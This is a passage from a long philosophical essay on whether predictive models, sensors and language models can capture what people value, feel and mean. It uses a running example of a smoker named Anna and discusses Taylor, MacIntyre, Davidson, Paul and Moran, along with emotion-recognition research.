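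In one experiment, human participants predicted the choices of artificial players, including one that always took the smaller payoff for itself. The researchers call this player masochistic, which is accurate because they programmed it to put a negative weight on its own payoff. Someone who saw only its choices could equally describe it as a selfish player that gets every decision wrong.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used a similar method on language models playing three games about shared resources. They estimated the models' preferences together with five sources of error, such as looking only one round ahead or repeating the previous move. Preferences inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others, but preferences from standard tests did not consistently help.

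This is good evidence against the degenerate pairs as working theories, because an observer can build them only if he already knows what the player will do in the new game. It isn't evidence against the opposite account, whose predictions carry over to new games equally well. Abels and colleagues had also told each language model what to care about, information nobody has about Anna, so they could compare the inferred preferences with the instructions.

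### Reasoning from one value to another

Most of what people value never shows up in their choices, because the occasion never arises. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because a scorpion would threaten things nearly everyone cares about, such as health.

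He argues that this is possible because people value many things as means to other things. In his main example, Miriam values being vaccinated against flu because she values not having flu. Someone who knows that she wants to avoid flu and that she believes the vaccine works can predict that she will want the vaccine, and someone who sees her getting vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu. A standard reward function might record only that vaccination is rewarding for Miriam, and not that she wants it in order to avoid flu.

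In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

Suppose Miriam rates flu at −100 and no flu at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine's impact is (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, being vaccinated is worth 4 overall. If she learned she was already immune, the impact would fall to zero and she would have no reason to get the injection.

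This lets an observer infer more, since he no longer needs to see a choice about every outcome. But he needs to know Miriam's beliefs, and he needs some values to start from. He also can't use the formula to check whether those starting values have the right sign. Reversing every basic value reverses every value derived from them, so a Miriam who wants flu and always acts against her wants would have equally orderly values. De Font-Reaulx treats inferring values from actions as a separate problem, and relies on the kind of inference that Evans and colleagues use to make progress on it.

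A value can also rest on a false belief, as Anna's preference for herbal cigarettes does. The means-end structure can show that she would stop wanting them if she knew the truth, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help someone like her get what she wants now.

### Looking at how the choice came about

The theorem is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether we could learn what a person wants from how her brain produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that will lose only if Bob holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want to win money and think, given the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two wants are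 exact opposites here, but both lead her to stay in.

If we could read the decision procedure in her head, we might be able to tell whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. A procedure that estimates her chances of winning from the cards and stays in when they are above 50% suggests that she wants the money. One that estimates her chances from Bob's manner and stays in when they are below 50% suggests that she wants him to win.

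This is a much better argument for Harari's sensors than their predictive accuracy, because sensors might record how a person makes a choice as well as what they choose. But the inference works only if we know which part of the procedure represents Alice's chance of winning. A programmer can label that part, though the label may be wrong. A brain has no labels, so someone who scanned Anna would have to establish that a pattern of activity represents wanting a cigarette and not merely expecting to smoke one. If they did this by checking which pattern comes before her purchases, they would again be inferring her wants from her behaviour.

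## Emotion: what a model of behaviour leaves out

Knowing what Anna feels would make it easier to tell whether she wants a cigarette or merely expects to smoke one. Many people doubt that any model could reveal this, because they think emotion is irreducible. They may mean that nobody can reliably read emotions from faces, voices and bodies. They may mean that an account of a feeling's causes and effects leaves out what the feeling is like. Or they may mean that an emotion is a judgement about what matters, so describing it requires saying what the person thinks is important. These claims are independent, and none of them implies that emotional people are hard to predict.

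### Reading feelings from faces and bodies

Much emotion-reading software assumes that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a wide-eyed gasp for fear. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the evidence for six emotions. Across 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with figures for single emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.31. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, while Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives a figure of about 35%.

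People also scowl when they are puzzled or determined, and most studies don't report how often. Suppose Anna is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 25 of those and in 45 of the other 900. A camera that labels every scowl as anger would miss 75 of her 100 angry moments and be wrong about 45 of her 70 scowls.

Sensors on the body have the same problem. When people are angry, their skin may conduct electricity better, worse or just as well as before. Barrett and colleagues found no measurement of the body or brain that reliably identifies one emotion across studies. They also point out that researchers need to know when a person is angry before they can look for signs of it, and usually they find out by asking her. Both points cast doubt on Harari's machine, which rates a woman's anger at 6.8 while she denies being angry. A bodily pattern that had accompanied her own reports of anger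 a thousand times would be decent evidence against her denial, but nobody has found a pattern that dependable.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones, with a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted faces. Defenders of basic emotions replied in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) that this is a large association, bigger than 76% of the average effects found in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology, and that a fairer selection of studies would have made it larger still. Both sides can be right about the size, because a correlation of 0.30 is large for a psychological theory but accounts for only 9% of the variation (0.3²),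 so it helps very little in judging one person's emotion from their face.

Another defence is that six emotions are too few. In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argue that a test of six stock faces doesn't measure how much faces reveal in general. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. The average facial reaction to a video predicted the average feeling viewers reported, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate. The instructions told viewers to use their faces expressively, which people alone with a screen don't normally do. Some of the researchers worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software.

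*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) examines a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each one for 40 emotions. The experts agree little on most of the emotions, so it is unclear whose judgement should count as the right answer. And because the portraits show no real person who feels anything, a model that matches the experts has learned how faces look to experts.

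El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast clips that listeners had labelled for emotion, then tested them on unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best models scored about 0.35 for how positive or negative the speaker felt, and close to zero for how calm or excited the speaker felt. Human observers of the same monologues did no better, so the low scores may be due less to the models than to how little people show of what they feel.

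Agreement was much higher when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. For a language model, agreement on positive or negative feeling reached 0.8 on the most significant monologues, compared with roughly zero on the least significant. The same model had judged which monologues were significant, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those judgements by hand, so the result needs repeating.

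Other recent tests have had mixed results. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), people using a conversational program reported feeling attentive on eight occasions, and face-reading software classified five of these as disgust. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) finds that these models misclassify rare emotions as common ones and make little use of the order of video frames. On written tests of emotional intelligence, however, the best language models often score at or above the human average, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025).

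Better data or more context may reduce these limits on naming emotions. Barrett and colleagues think that facial movements might become diagnostic if researchers measured them together with the situation, the culture and the person's history. But predicting a choice may not require naming the emotion. If a shop found that Anna buys more when her heart beats faster, it could use the pattern without knowing whether she was angry, frightened or hurrying for her bus.

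### What a feeling is like

Suppose the sensors improved until they never mistook one emotion for another. Some philosophers think they would still leave out how the emotion feels. Thomas Nagel gave the best-known version of this thought in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), using an animal that finds its way by sonar:

1. There is something it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar.
2. To grasp what it is like, one has to take up the bat's point of view, or one close to it.
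3. Objective science makes progress by leaving particular points of view behind.
4. So an objective account of the bat's brain and behaviour, however complete, doesn't convey what its experience is like.

Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how experience could be physical, not that it is non-physical. Frank Jackson went further in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, started the current debate. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. She then leaves the room and sees something red.

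1. Before leaving, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
2. On seeing red, she learns a further fact, namely what seeing red is like.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.
4. So physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false.

Physicalists mostly attack the second step. Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything, and suspects that we think she would only because we can't imagine knowing so much. David Lewis held that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no new information. Others say she learns only an old fact in a new form, as when someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* finds out that Samuel Clemens did. Jackson eventually gave up his own conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* discusses his retraction.

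Whether Jackson or Lewis was right hardly matters for prediction. Suppose that Ruth, who has never lost anyone, can predict everything a widower called Martin does. She knows that he will lay two places at breakfast, take a longer route to avoid the hospital, and leave a party when the band plays a certain song. On Jackson's 1982 view, there is a fact about Martin's grief that Ruth doesn't know, while on Lewis's view she has all the facts but can't imagine grieving. If her own husband died next year, she might well say that she had never understood what Martin went through, but her forecasts about him could not improve, because they were already perfect.

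Jackson's original view even implies that they couldn't improve. It was a form of epiphenomenalism, as Speaks (2018), in *The knowledge argument*, notes, which means that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. Feelings of that kind could never make anyone's behaviour harder to predict. (They also couldn't be what makes Mary exclaim at the sight of red, which is a good reason to doubt the view.)

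What Ruth lacks still matters, because if she had to decide how much to sacrifice to spare Martin another month of grief, she would have to take his word, or someone else's, for how bad it is. But she can learn about his values, for instance that he loved his wife and misses their breakfasts, just as a colour-blind critic can learn that a painter cares about red. A program could learn this too, whether or not it could ever feel grief.

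### Emotions as judgements about what matters

Suppose a doctor offers Martin a pill that would end his grief by the evening, with no side effects. He refuses, saying that it would be wrong to feel nothing so soon after she died. He would hardly object in this way to a painkiller for a toothache. Robert Solomon, in *The Passions* (1976), and Martha Nussbaum, in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), explain the difference by arguing that emotions are judgements. On Nussbaum's account, Martin's grief includes the judgement that he has lost someone of great importance to his life. Fear includes the judgement that something one cares about is in danger, and anger includes the judgement that someone has done wrong.

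A description of Martin's grief therefore has to include what he is grieving about. "Sadness: 8.1 out of 10" would fit a man who had lost his job equally well. According to appraisal theory, a related idea in psychology, emotions arise from evaluations of an event, such as how much it affects a person's goals. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which these evaluations directly produce particular facial movements. El-Tawil and colleagues chose to test personal significance because of this theory.

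The usual objection to the view that emotions are judgements is that someone can have an emotion without the matching judgement. A passenger may sincerely believe that flying is safe and still be terrified throughout the flight. Babies and dogs feel fear without being able to state a judgement. Defenders answer that the passenger holds two conflicting judgements, and that a judgement can be a way of seeing something as dangerous, without words. These answers use the word "judgement" far more broadly than usual. It seems safer to say that emotions usually involve taking something to matter, so measuring only their strength leaves out part of what they are.

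Models can identify some emotions. A language model that read Martin's letters, for example, could report that he was mourning his wife. But a model that has only the strength of a reaction and the behaviour that follows may not be able to tell what the emotion is about. If the kiosk closed and Anna's wristband correctly registered anger, she might be angry with the council for taking away a pleasure, or with herself for minding so much. A model might predict her pulse and her next purchase without distinguishing the two, although they suggest opposite things about whether she thinks smoking is worth wanting. Asking her would help, though putting a feeling into words can change it.

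### Feelings that help people decide

There is good reason to think that feelings regularly influence decisions, although many of Harari's critics think he goes too far in claiming that feelings are biochemical algorithms. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that when people consider an option, their bodies partly re-create the feelings that followed similar choices in the past. He called these reactions *somatic markers*. For example, unease about a risky investment could steer someone away from it before she had finished the calculations.

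Damasio and his colleagues tested the idea on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. Such patients keep normal intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life. In the test, known as the Iowa Gambling Task, each player starts with $2,000 and makes 100 choices among four decks of cards. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that cards from decks A and B pay $100 and cards from C and D pay $50, but some cards also carry penalties. Ten cards from A or B lose $250 overall, and ten from C or D gain $250.

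Healthy players tended to move towards the safe decks, while the patients kept choosing the risky ones. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky card. *Bittersweet memories and somatic marker hypothesis* gives this sweating as an example of a marker guiding the choice.

Later researchers have questioned nearly every part of this. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that players may simply work out which decks pay, and that it is unclear whether the feelings come before or after the choices. Healthy players are also less sensible than the original account implied. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which they prefer deck B, a losing deck whose penalties are large but rare. They seem to respond more to how often they lose than to how much. Supporters reply that none of these objections refutes the hypothesis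 and that other evidence, such as brain imaging, supports it. They also say that Damasio never claimed that markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning.

The task is therefore weak evidence for Damasio's particular mechanism. But if something like it is right, a predictive model can use signs of feeling as additional data. A sweat response before risky choices, for example, could help predict which card the player picks next, even though it would not show whether the player was afraid, excited or ashamed.

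### Calm people and their future cravings

People can be bad at predicting how their own feelings will affect them. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the *hot-cold empathy gap*. Someone who is calm ("cold") underestimates how much hunger, anger or craving will change what she wants, and someone who has such a feeling ("hot") underestimates how much she will change when it passes. In *The heat of the moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked male students, some of whom were aroused, about sexual situations. Arousal strongly affected their answers about what appealed to them, what morally questionable things they would do to obtain sex, and whether they would risk their health. The questions were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show what the students would have done.

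*Hot-cold empathy gap* describes a 2008 study by Sayette and colleagues that is closer to Anna's case. Smokers, some of whom were craving a cigarette at the time, predicted how they would respond to a strong craving in a later session. Those who were not craving one when they made the prediction underestimated how much they would want to smoke.

Loewenstein and two colleagues attributed such mistakes to the difficulty of imagining being in a different bodily state. *Predicting Hunger*, the original report of the experiment in which workers ordered snacks a week ahead, says they compared this with the difficulty of understanding other people. Yet having had a feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting what it will make someone do. Ruth predicts Martin's grief perfectly without having felt any, while Anna has had thousands of cravings and still misjudges the next one.

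An outside model can therefore predict a person's choices better than the person can. The empathy gap may be one reason why a record of Anna's purchases predicts what she does in the morning better than her evening promises do. She could use such a forecast herself while still calm, for instance by leaving her bank card with a friend overnight.

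## Meaning and self-interpretation

A forecast of Anna's cravings doesn't show what smoking means to her. She might think of the morning cigarette as a treat she has earned or as proof that she has no willpower, and her pulse could be the same either way. Some philosophers think no predictive model can capture this kind of meaning, because people partly create it by how they describe their own lives. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gave the best-known version of this argument in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) and returned to it in *Self-interpreting animals*.

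### Taylor's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. People's actions and situations have a meaning for them.
2. That meaning depends partly on their own descriptions.
3. New descriptions can therefore change what they feel and do.
4. So no neutral data can settle what someone feels or is doing.
5. Exact prediction therefore fails when people acquire new concepts.

Charles Taylor argues that a thing's meaning depends on what people contrast it with. For example, a boss may see an employee's manner as respectful, cringing, ironic or insolent. Each description makes sense only because the others are available, and only in a society where some people give orders to others.

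Taylor illustrates the second step with shame. We can explain shame only by mentioning humiliating situations and the wish to hide. But a humiliating situation is one that makes people ashamed, and hiding out of shame is different from hiding from a gunman. Someone who understood none of these ideas couldn't learn one from the others.

Taylor argues that words do more than label feelings that are already there. A powerful novel can make a reader aware of an emotion she had never noticed, and he sees no neat line between recognising an emotion better and becoming able to feel it differently. He also argues that believing one has a feeling does not make it true, since people can deceive themselves about what they feel.

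Suppose Anna has always called her morning cigarette a treat. A friend tells her that it mostly relieves the withdrawal caused by the previous one. If she accepts this, she may stop feeling rewarded and start feeling slightly cheated, which might affect how much she smokes. This is a plausible example of the third step, but Taylor supports that step with examples like this rather than measurements, so it is unclear how often a new description changes a feeling, or by how much.

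The fourth step is about what Taylor calls *brute data*, which nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation. He accepts that some actions come close. Someone who raises her hand at the right point in a meeting has voted for the motion. But she may also be saving her party's honour or defending free speech, and a list of votes doesn't show which. A researcher could ask her, but writing the questions already requires a view of what might matter to her. For example, the Fragile Families survey recorded Hennessey's violent relationship with her mother as "not very close".

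In 1991 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn replied that natural scientists don't have brute data either. The ancient Greeks grouped the sun with the planets, so even a list of what is in the sky depends on concepts. If Kuhn is right, the human and natural sciences differ less than Taylor thought. The fourth step limits what anyone can conclude from till receipts about whether Anna was, say, rewarding herself or giving in when she bought the cigarettes. A model can still predict purchases, because a receipt is about as close to brute data as a vote.

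Taylor gives three reasons why exact prediction is impossible. First, nobody can shield human affairs, or the weather, from outside interference. Second, interpretations are less precise than physical measurements, and small differences in interpretation can lead to very different forecasts. Third, and in his view most basic, people change what they are by changing how they define themselves. Astronomers can describe every past and future state of the solar system with the same variables, but a medieval Catholic could have described the Puritans only as heretics. Historians now explain medieval Catholicism and Puritanism as attitudes to "the sacred", a general concept that neither group had.

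Smoking provides a smaller example. Before people had the idea of passive smoking, they saw a smoker who lit up in an office as sociable, or at worst a nuisance. Afterwards they saw her as harming her colleagues, and she could feel guilty about it. A forecaster working before then could have had perfect records of every smoker and still have had no variable for that guilt.

Taylor denies only that exact prediction is possible, so a model can still be right about Anna on 95 mornings in 100. He also says that we can't judge the human sciences by how well they predict. That goes too far, because many of their predictions concern periods in which nobody's concepts change much.

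### Strong evaluation

People also use descriptions to judge their own desires. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that what makes someone a person is the capacity to want to have, or to be free of, certain desires, as when Anna wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. In Due Course's *Charles Taylor* explains that Taylor welcomed this idea and added that people also rank their desires as worthy or unworthy, noble or base, which he called *strong evaluation*. In *weak evaluation*, they only work out which of the things they want would please them most.

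Suppose Anna walks past the kiosk because she is saving for a holiday. She wants both the cigarettes and the holiday, can't afford both, and wants the holiday more. If she won the lottery, she would no longer have a reason to walk past. But suppose she walks past because she thinks it is degrading to let a craving control her mornings. She thinks she shouldn't give in to the craving, however strong it is. She would still have this reason if she won the lottery or if the cigarettes were free.

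An economist could add "avoiding degradation" to the list of things Anna wants and give it a weight. This might predict her purchases well, but it would miss the difference between a desire that her other desires outweigh and one that she condemns. That difference matters if someone offers to change her desires. Suppose a pill would let her smoke without minding being ruled by cravings. She might take it if she only wanted to feel better, but as a strong evaluator she would probably refuse, because the pill would remove the standard by which she objects to smoking.

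Taylor thinks that everyone needs such standards. *Human agents as strong evaluators* agrees that people without them would be in crisis, and defends Taylor against possible counterexamples from Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston. Flanagan's doubt seems reasonable, since many people have a secure sense of who they are without often asking whether their desires are noble. Strong evaluations can also harm the person who makes them, as when a woman brought up to think that ambition is unbecoming condemns a desire that would have served her well.

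### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre at first drew a more radical conclusion than Taylor. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social life doesn't have, so attempts to explain society scientifically must fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, pointing out that it would make social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper, but argued that many human events are unpredictable because self-interpretation helps make them what they are.

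By the time he wrote *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre accepted that people can often explain what they couldn't have predicted, and that timetables, habits and statistical regularities make much of social life predictable. But he identified four permanent sources of unpredictability: new ideas, decisions people haven't made yet, attempts to outguess one another, and accidents.

His argument about new ideas comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by rational methods. Mises Wire identifies the claim that this growth can't be predicted as the key step. Popper's reason, as quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

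In MacIntyre's illustration, a man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that no one is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

MacIntyre limits this argument to "radically new" concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines in advance because he already had the ideas of flying and of a machine. But passive smoking also combines two familiar ideas, so it may not count as radically new, and it still changed what lighting a cigarette meant. Under MacIntyre's argument, people can also still predict that someone will make a discovery, as long as they don't say what it is. A charity might reasonably forecast a cure for a disease within twenty years without knowing how it will work.

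A computer that could simulate the inventor's brain faster than she thinks would print a description of the wheel before she came up with it. Popper's argument allows this, but implies that the computer would have produced the invention first. In support of Popper's argument, MacIntyre claims that no program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians will prove within ten years, because Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. But a forecaster needs to decide only some statements. A program could search for proofs and list the statements it had proved, though it too would have the proofs before the mathematicians did.

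MacIntyre argues that people can't predict their own choices before making them. An observer may be able to predict Anna's choice, but he can't predict his own future decisions, which may affect her. This is a much bigger problem for a friend or an adviser than for an observer who stays out of her life.

People who are trying to outguess one another are harder to predict because they hide their plans and often have several aims at once. A union leader negotiating over pay may also be hoping for a job with the employer. MacIntyre adds that the participants have no list of the players and the rules. In a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg, a moderately good player can win as the Confederates, although General Lee lost the real battle. The player knows which units will arrive and where the battlefield ends, and Lee didn't. Most of the tests that Centaur passed resemble the board game because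 the experimenters had already set the options.

Accidents, such as the cold that led Napoleon to delegate command at Waterloo, upset forecasts for the same reason that the unexpected death of Bella's father does. MacIntyre thinks all four sources of unpredictability are compatible with strict determinism. A society of computers that made decisions and competed with one another would also be unpredictable in these ways, even though an engineer could explain every electrical impulse.

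### Classifications that change people

New concepts can also change the people they describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a *looping effect*. Experts introduce a classification, the people they classify learn about it and change how they behave, and the experts then have to revise the classification. Hearing a forecast can affect someone in a similar way, but a classification also gives her a new way to understand herself.

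Hacking's most detailed case is multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seem to have two or more separate identities. According to Hacking, it was rare in the early 1970s, but by 1992 hundreds of people were being treated for it in every sizeable North American town. The symptoms also changed. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17. Patients had learned from doctors, books and television what to expect, and doctors added the new symptoms to their descriptions of the disorder.

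Some psychiatrists and psychologists think the condition is a response to severe childhood abuse, and that doctors found more cases because they had started looking. Others, including the psychologist Nicholas Spanos, argued that patients learned the role from therapists and the media. Both sides may be partly right, because the diagnosis could have shaped how patients expressed distress they already had. The rise in numbers doesn't settle the matter, since better detection and learned symptoms would each produce it.

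Philosophers have asked whether looping is special to people. The anthropologist Mary Douglas pointed out that microbes also change, becoming resistant after doctors classify them as harmful and attack them with drugs. Hacking answered that microbes change without being aware of how doctors classify them, whereas people can change because they are aware. This difference doesn't make people less predictable than microbes. A model trained on patients from 1970 would have failed on those of 1990, but a model retrained every year might have done fairly well.

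### Davidson on strict laws

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had a different reason for doubting that a science of the mind could be exact. In *Mental Events* (1970), he defended three claims that seem to conflict:

- Mental events, such as decisions, cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones.
- Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
- No strict laws exist for predicting or explaining mental events.

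He reconciled them by arguing that each mental event that helps cause something physical is also a physical event, and that the strict law applies to it under its physical description. Similarly, the laws of physics apply to the storm that ruined Anna's picnic, although none of them is about picnics.

Davidson's case for the third claim depends on how we work out what people think. Suppose Anna says she is going to the kiosk for stamps and comes back with cigarettes. She may have lied, changed her mind, or found that the kiosk had no stamps. To choose among these explanations, we look for the combination of beliefs and wants that makes the best sense of everything else she says and does, and we may revise it later. Physicists have no reason to make a neuron's behaviour look sensible. Davidson concluded that no exact law can connect mental and physical descriptions, because they are governed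 by such different standards.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that if events cause things only through strict physical laws, then whether an event is a decision makes no difference to what it causes. This is a serious problem for Davidson's account of the mind. But Davidson's argument rules out only strict laws about people, so it leaves room for predictive models that deal in probabilities. He accepted rough generalisations about people, and geologists and doctors also rely on generalisations that have exceptions.

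Davidson's argument has more force against Harari's sensors. A brain pattern that had always accompanied Anna's desire to smoke might one day appear while everything she said and did suggested that she didn't want to smoke. On Davidson's view, we would then have to consider reinterpreting the pattern, because no law would require us to overrule the rest of the evidence about her.

### Choices that change the chooser

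People sometimes have to choose without knowing what an option will be like or what they will care about afterwards. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love it, but that no human can understand why. Her main real example is having a first child, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

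1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person imagines what each outcome would be like for her and compares how much she would value them.
2. Nobody can know what having a child of her own will be like before she has one.
3. Having a child may also change what she values.
4. So she can't make this choice rationally in the usual way.

Critics of the second step say that people learn a lot about parenthood from friends, nieces and younger siblings. A model could also help by reporting how similar people felt after having children. Paul replies that someone who relied on such statistics alone would no longer be deciding from her own point of view. But many people sensibly rely on statistics to choose medical treatments, so this seems to be a drawback of using the model rather than a reason to ignore it.

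A bigger problem is that a choice can change a person's values. Suppose Anna would now rate life with a child at 3 out of 10 and life without one at 7, and a model correctly predicts that after having a child she would rate them at 9 and 5. She would be glad of her choice either way. Even if she knows both her present and future preferences, she still has to decide which to go by.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, suggests combining the values of a person's present and future selves, with a weight for each. If Anna gives them equal weight, both lives score 6:

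(3 + 9) / 2 = (7 + 5) / 2 = 6

Any other weights would favour one life over the other, and she can't tell from the predictions which weights to use. Paul proposes instead that Anna ask herself whether she wants to discover what it is like to be a parent and who she would become.

### Interpretations as causes

Naturalists think the methods of the natural sciences also suit the study of people. They reply to Taylor that people's self-interpretations help cause their actions, so a model can include those interpretations. Salmon, in *Explanation in the Social Sciences*, traces this view to John Stuart Mill, who held that thoughts and feelings cause actions and that researchers can study the connection with the same methods they use in physics. If Anna smokes less once she stops calling the cigarette a treat, her choice of word is useful data. *Comments on MacIntyre* (2013) also defends natural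 science as a model for dealing with some of the messiness of social science, but suggests that people have somewhat misunderstood explanation in natural science.

In the PreFer challenge, the best forecasts of births relied heavily on people's stated intentions, which are self-interpretations. This supports the naturalists on everyday prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that treating someone as having beliefs and desires is a way of predicting what they will do. If Anna agrees to meet a friend at the station at noon, the friend can predict where she will be without knowing anything about her neurons.

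Language models strengthen this reply. In 1971 Taylor described computer models of intelligence as the latest attempt to replace interpretation with explicit procedures applied to brute data. A language model does take in strings of characters that a machine can recognise, but people wrote most of that text, and in diaries, novels and online forums they were often interpreting themselves. A model can learn from such text that smokers who call a cigarette a treat tend to talk differently about quitting from smokers who call it a crutch. The interviews that Park and colleagues used are the same kind of material.

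How much this helps depends on the text. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave language models people's Facebook posts, the models' predictions of personality didn't consistently improve. A language model also can't learn from descriptions that nobody has written yet. It might combine old ideas into a new one, as Verne did, but to forecast the words people will use to understand themselves in thirty years, it would have to come up with those words first. Once people start using a new concept, developers can add it to the training data, so each gap is temporary, but new ones will keep appearing.

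A model given Anna's messages could also suggest a new description to her, for example that she smokes to get ten minutes away from her colleagues. If she agrees, she may start taking breaks without a cigarette, and the description will then fit her less well. Taylor expected this of any interpretation clearer than a person's own, because adopting it would change the person's behaviour. If Anna rejects the description, it may still be right, since people deceive themselves. But accurate forecasts wouldn't prove it, because "she wants nicotine" might predict the same purchases.

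Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, argues that an algorithm's knowledge of a person can be vast and outperform her own without being a better version of self-understanding. Razinsky describes self-understanding as a continuing attempt to make sense of one's experience, by someone who cares how things turn out. It is also partial and biased, and Razinsky considers these failures so essential to being a subject that knowing someone perfectly, without such failures, would not be knowing her at all. That last claim is hard to accept, because a friend who sees through someone's excuses surely knows her better for it, and a complete account of her could include the excuses.

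The point about self-understanding as an activity is more convincing. When Anna says "I've given up smoking", she is partly reporting a fact and partly making a resolution. Her purchase record may justify a forecast that she will buy cigarettes again within a week. Even a correct forecast wouldn't show that she was insincere, or settle whether smoking again would be a lapse or a return to normal. That depends partly on whether she still regards herself as someone who has given up, and on whether she acts on that. If she went on buying cigarettes every morning for ten years, her friends would be entitled to stop believing her.

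## Predicting a person's choice and the right to make it

When Anna says "I've given up smoking", her friends can treat it as a forecast, but she also has to decide whether to make it true. The philosopher Richard Moran builds on this difference in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Someone who asks herself "What will I do?" may want a prediction, which she should base on evidence such as her past behaviour. Or she may be trying to decide, in which case she should weigh the reasons for and against each option, and she answers the question by making up her mind.

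Moran takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943), a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he next comes near a gaming table, he expects the resolution to hold him back, as if it were a fact about him like his height, but it doesn't. A resolution can hold him back only while he stands by it, so he has to make it again at the table. He would also be avoiding the decision if he said "I know what I'm like, so I'm going to play". That may be an excellent prediction, and his record may be a good reason to stay out of casinos, but neither gives him a reason to play.

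The American philosopher Isaac Levi made a stronger claim, that deliberation crowds out prediction. He held that people can't coherently assign probabilities to the options they are still choosing between. One argument for this uses bets, which philosophers often treat as a measure of how strongly someone believes something. If Anna thinks there is a 95% chance she will buy cigarettes this morning, she should be willing to pay up to 95p for a ticket that pays £1 if she does. But the ticket would give her a new reason to buy them. She could pay 99p and then make sure she won, so the price she would pay doesn't measure what she believed beforehand.

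Alan Hájek, another philosopher, replied in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that this makes bets a poor measure of such beliefs but doesn't show that people lack them. A cold thermometer changes the temperature of a small cup of tea, but the tea had a temperature beforehand. Hájek seems right, since Anna can think she will probably give in and still weigh her reasons at the kiosk. But Moran's point still holds, because a 95% chance of buying doesn't settle whether she should buy.

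### Patients who cannot decide

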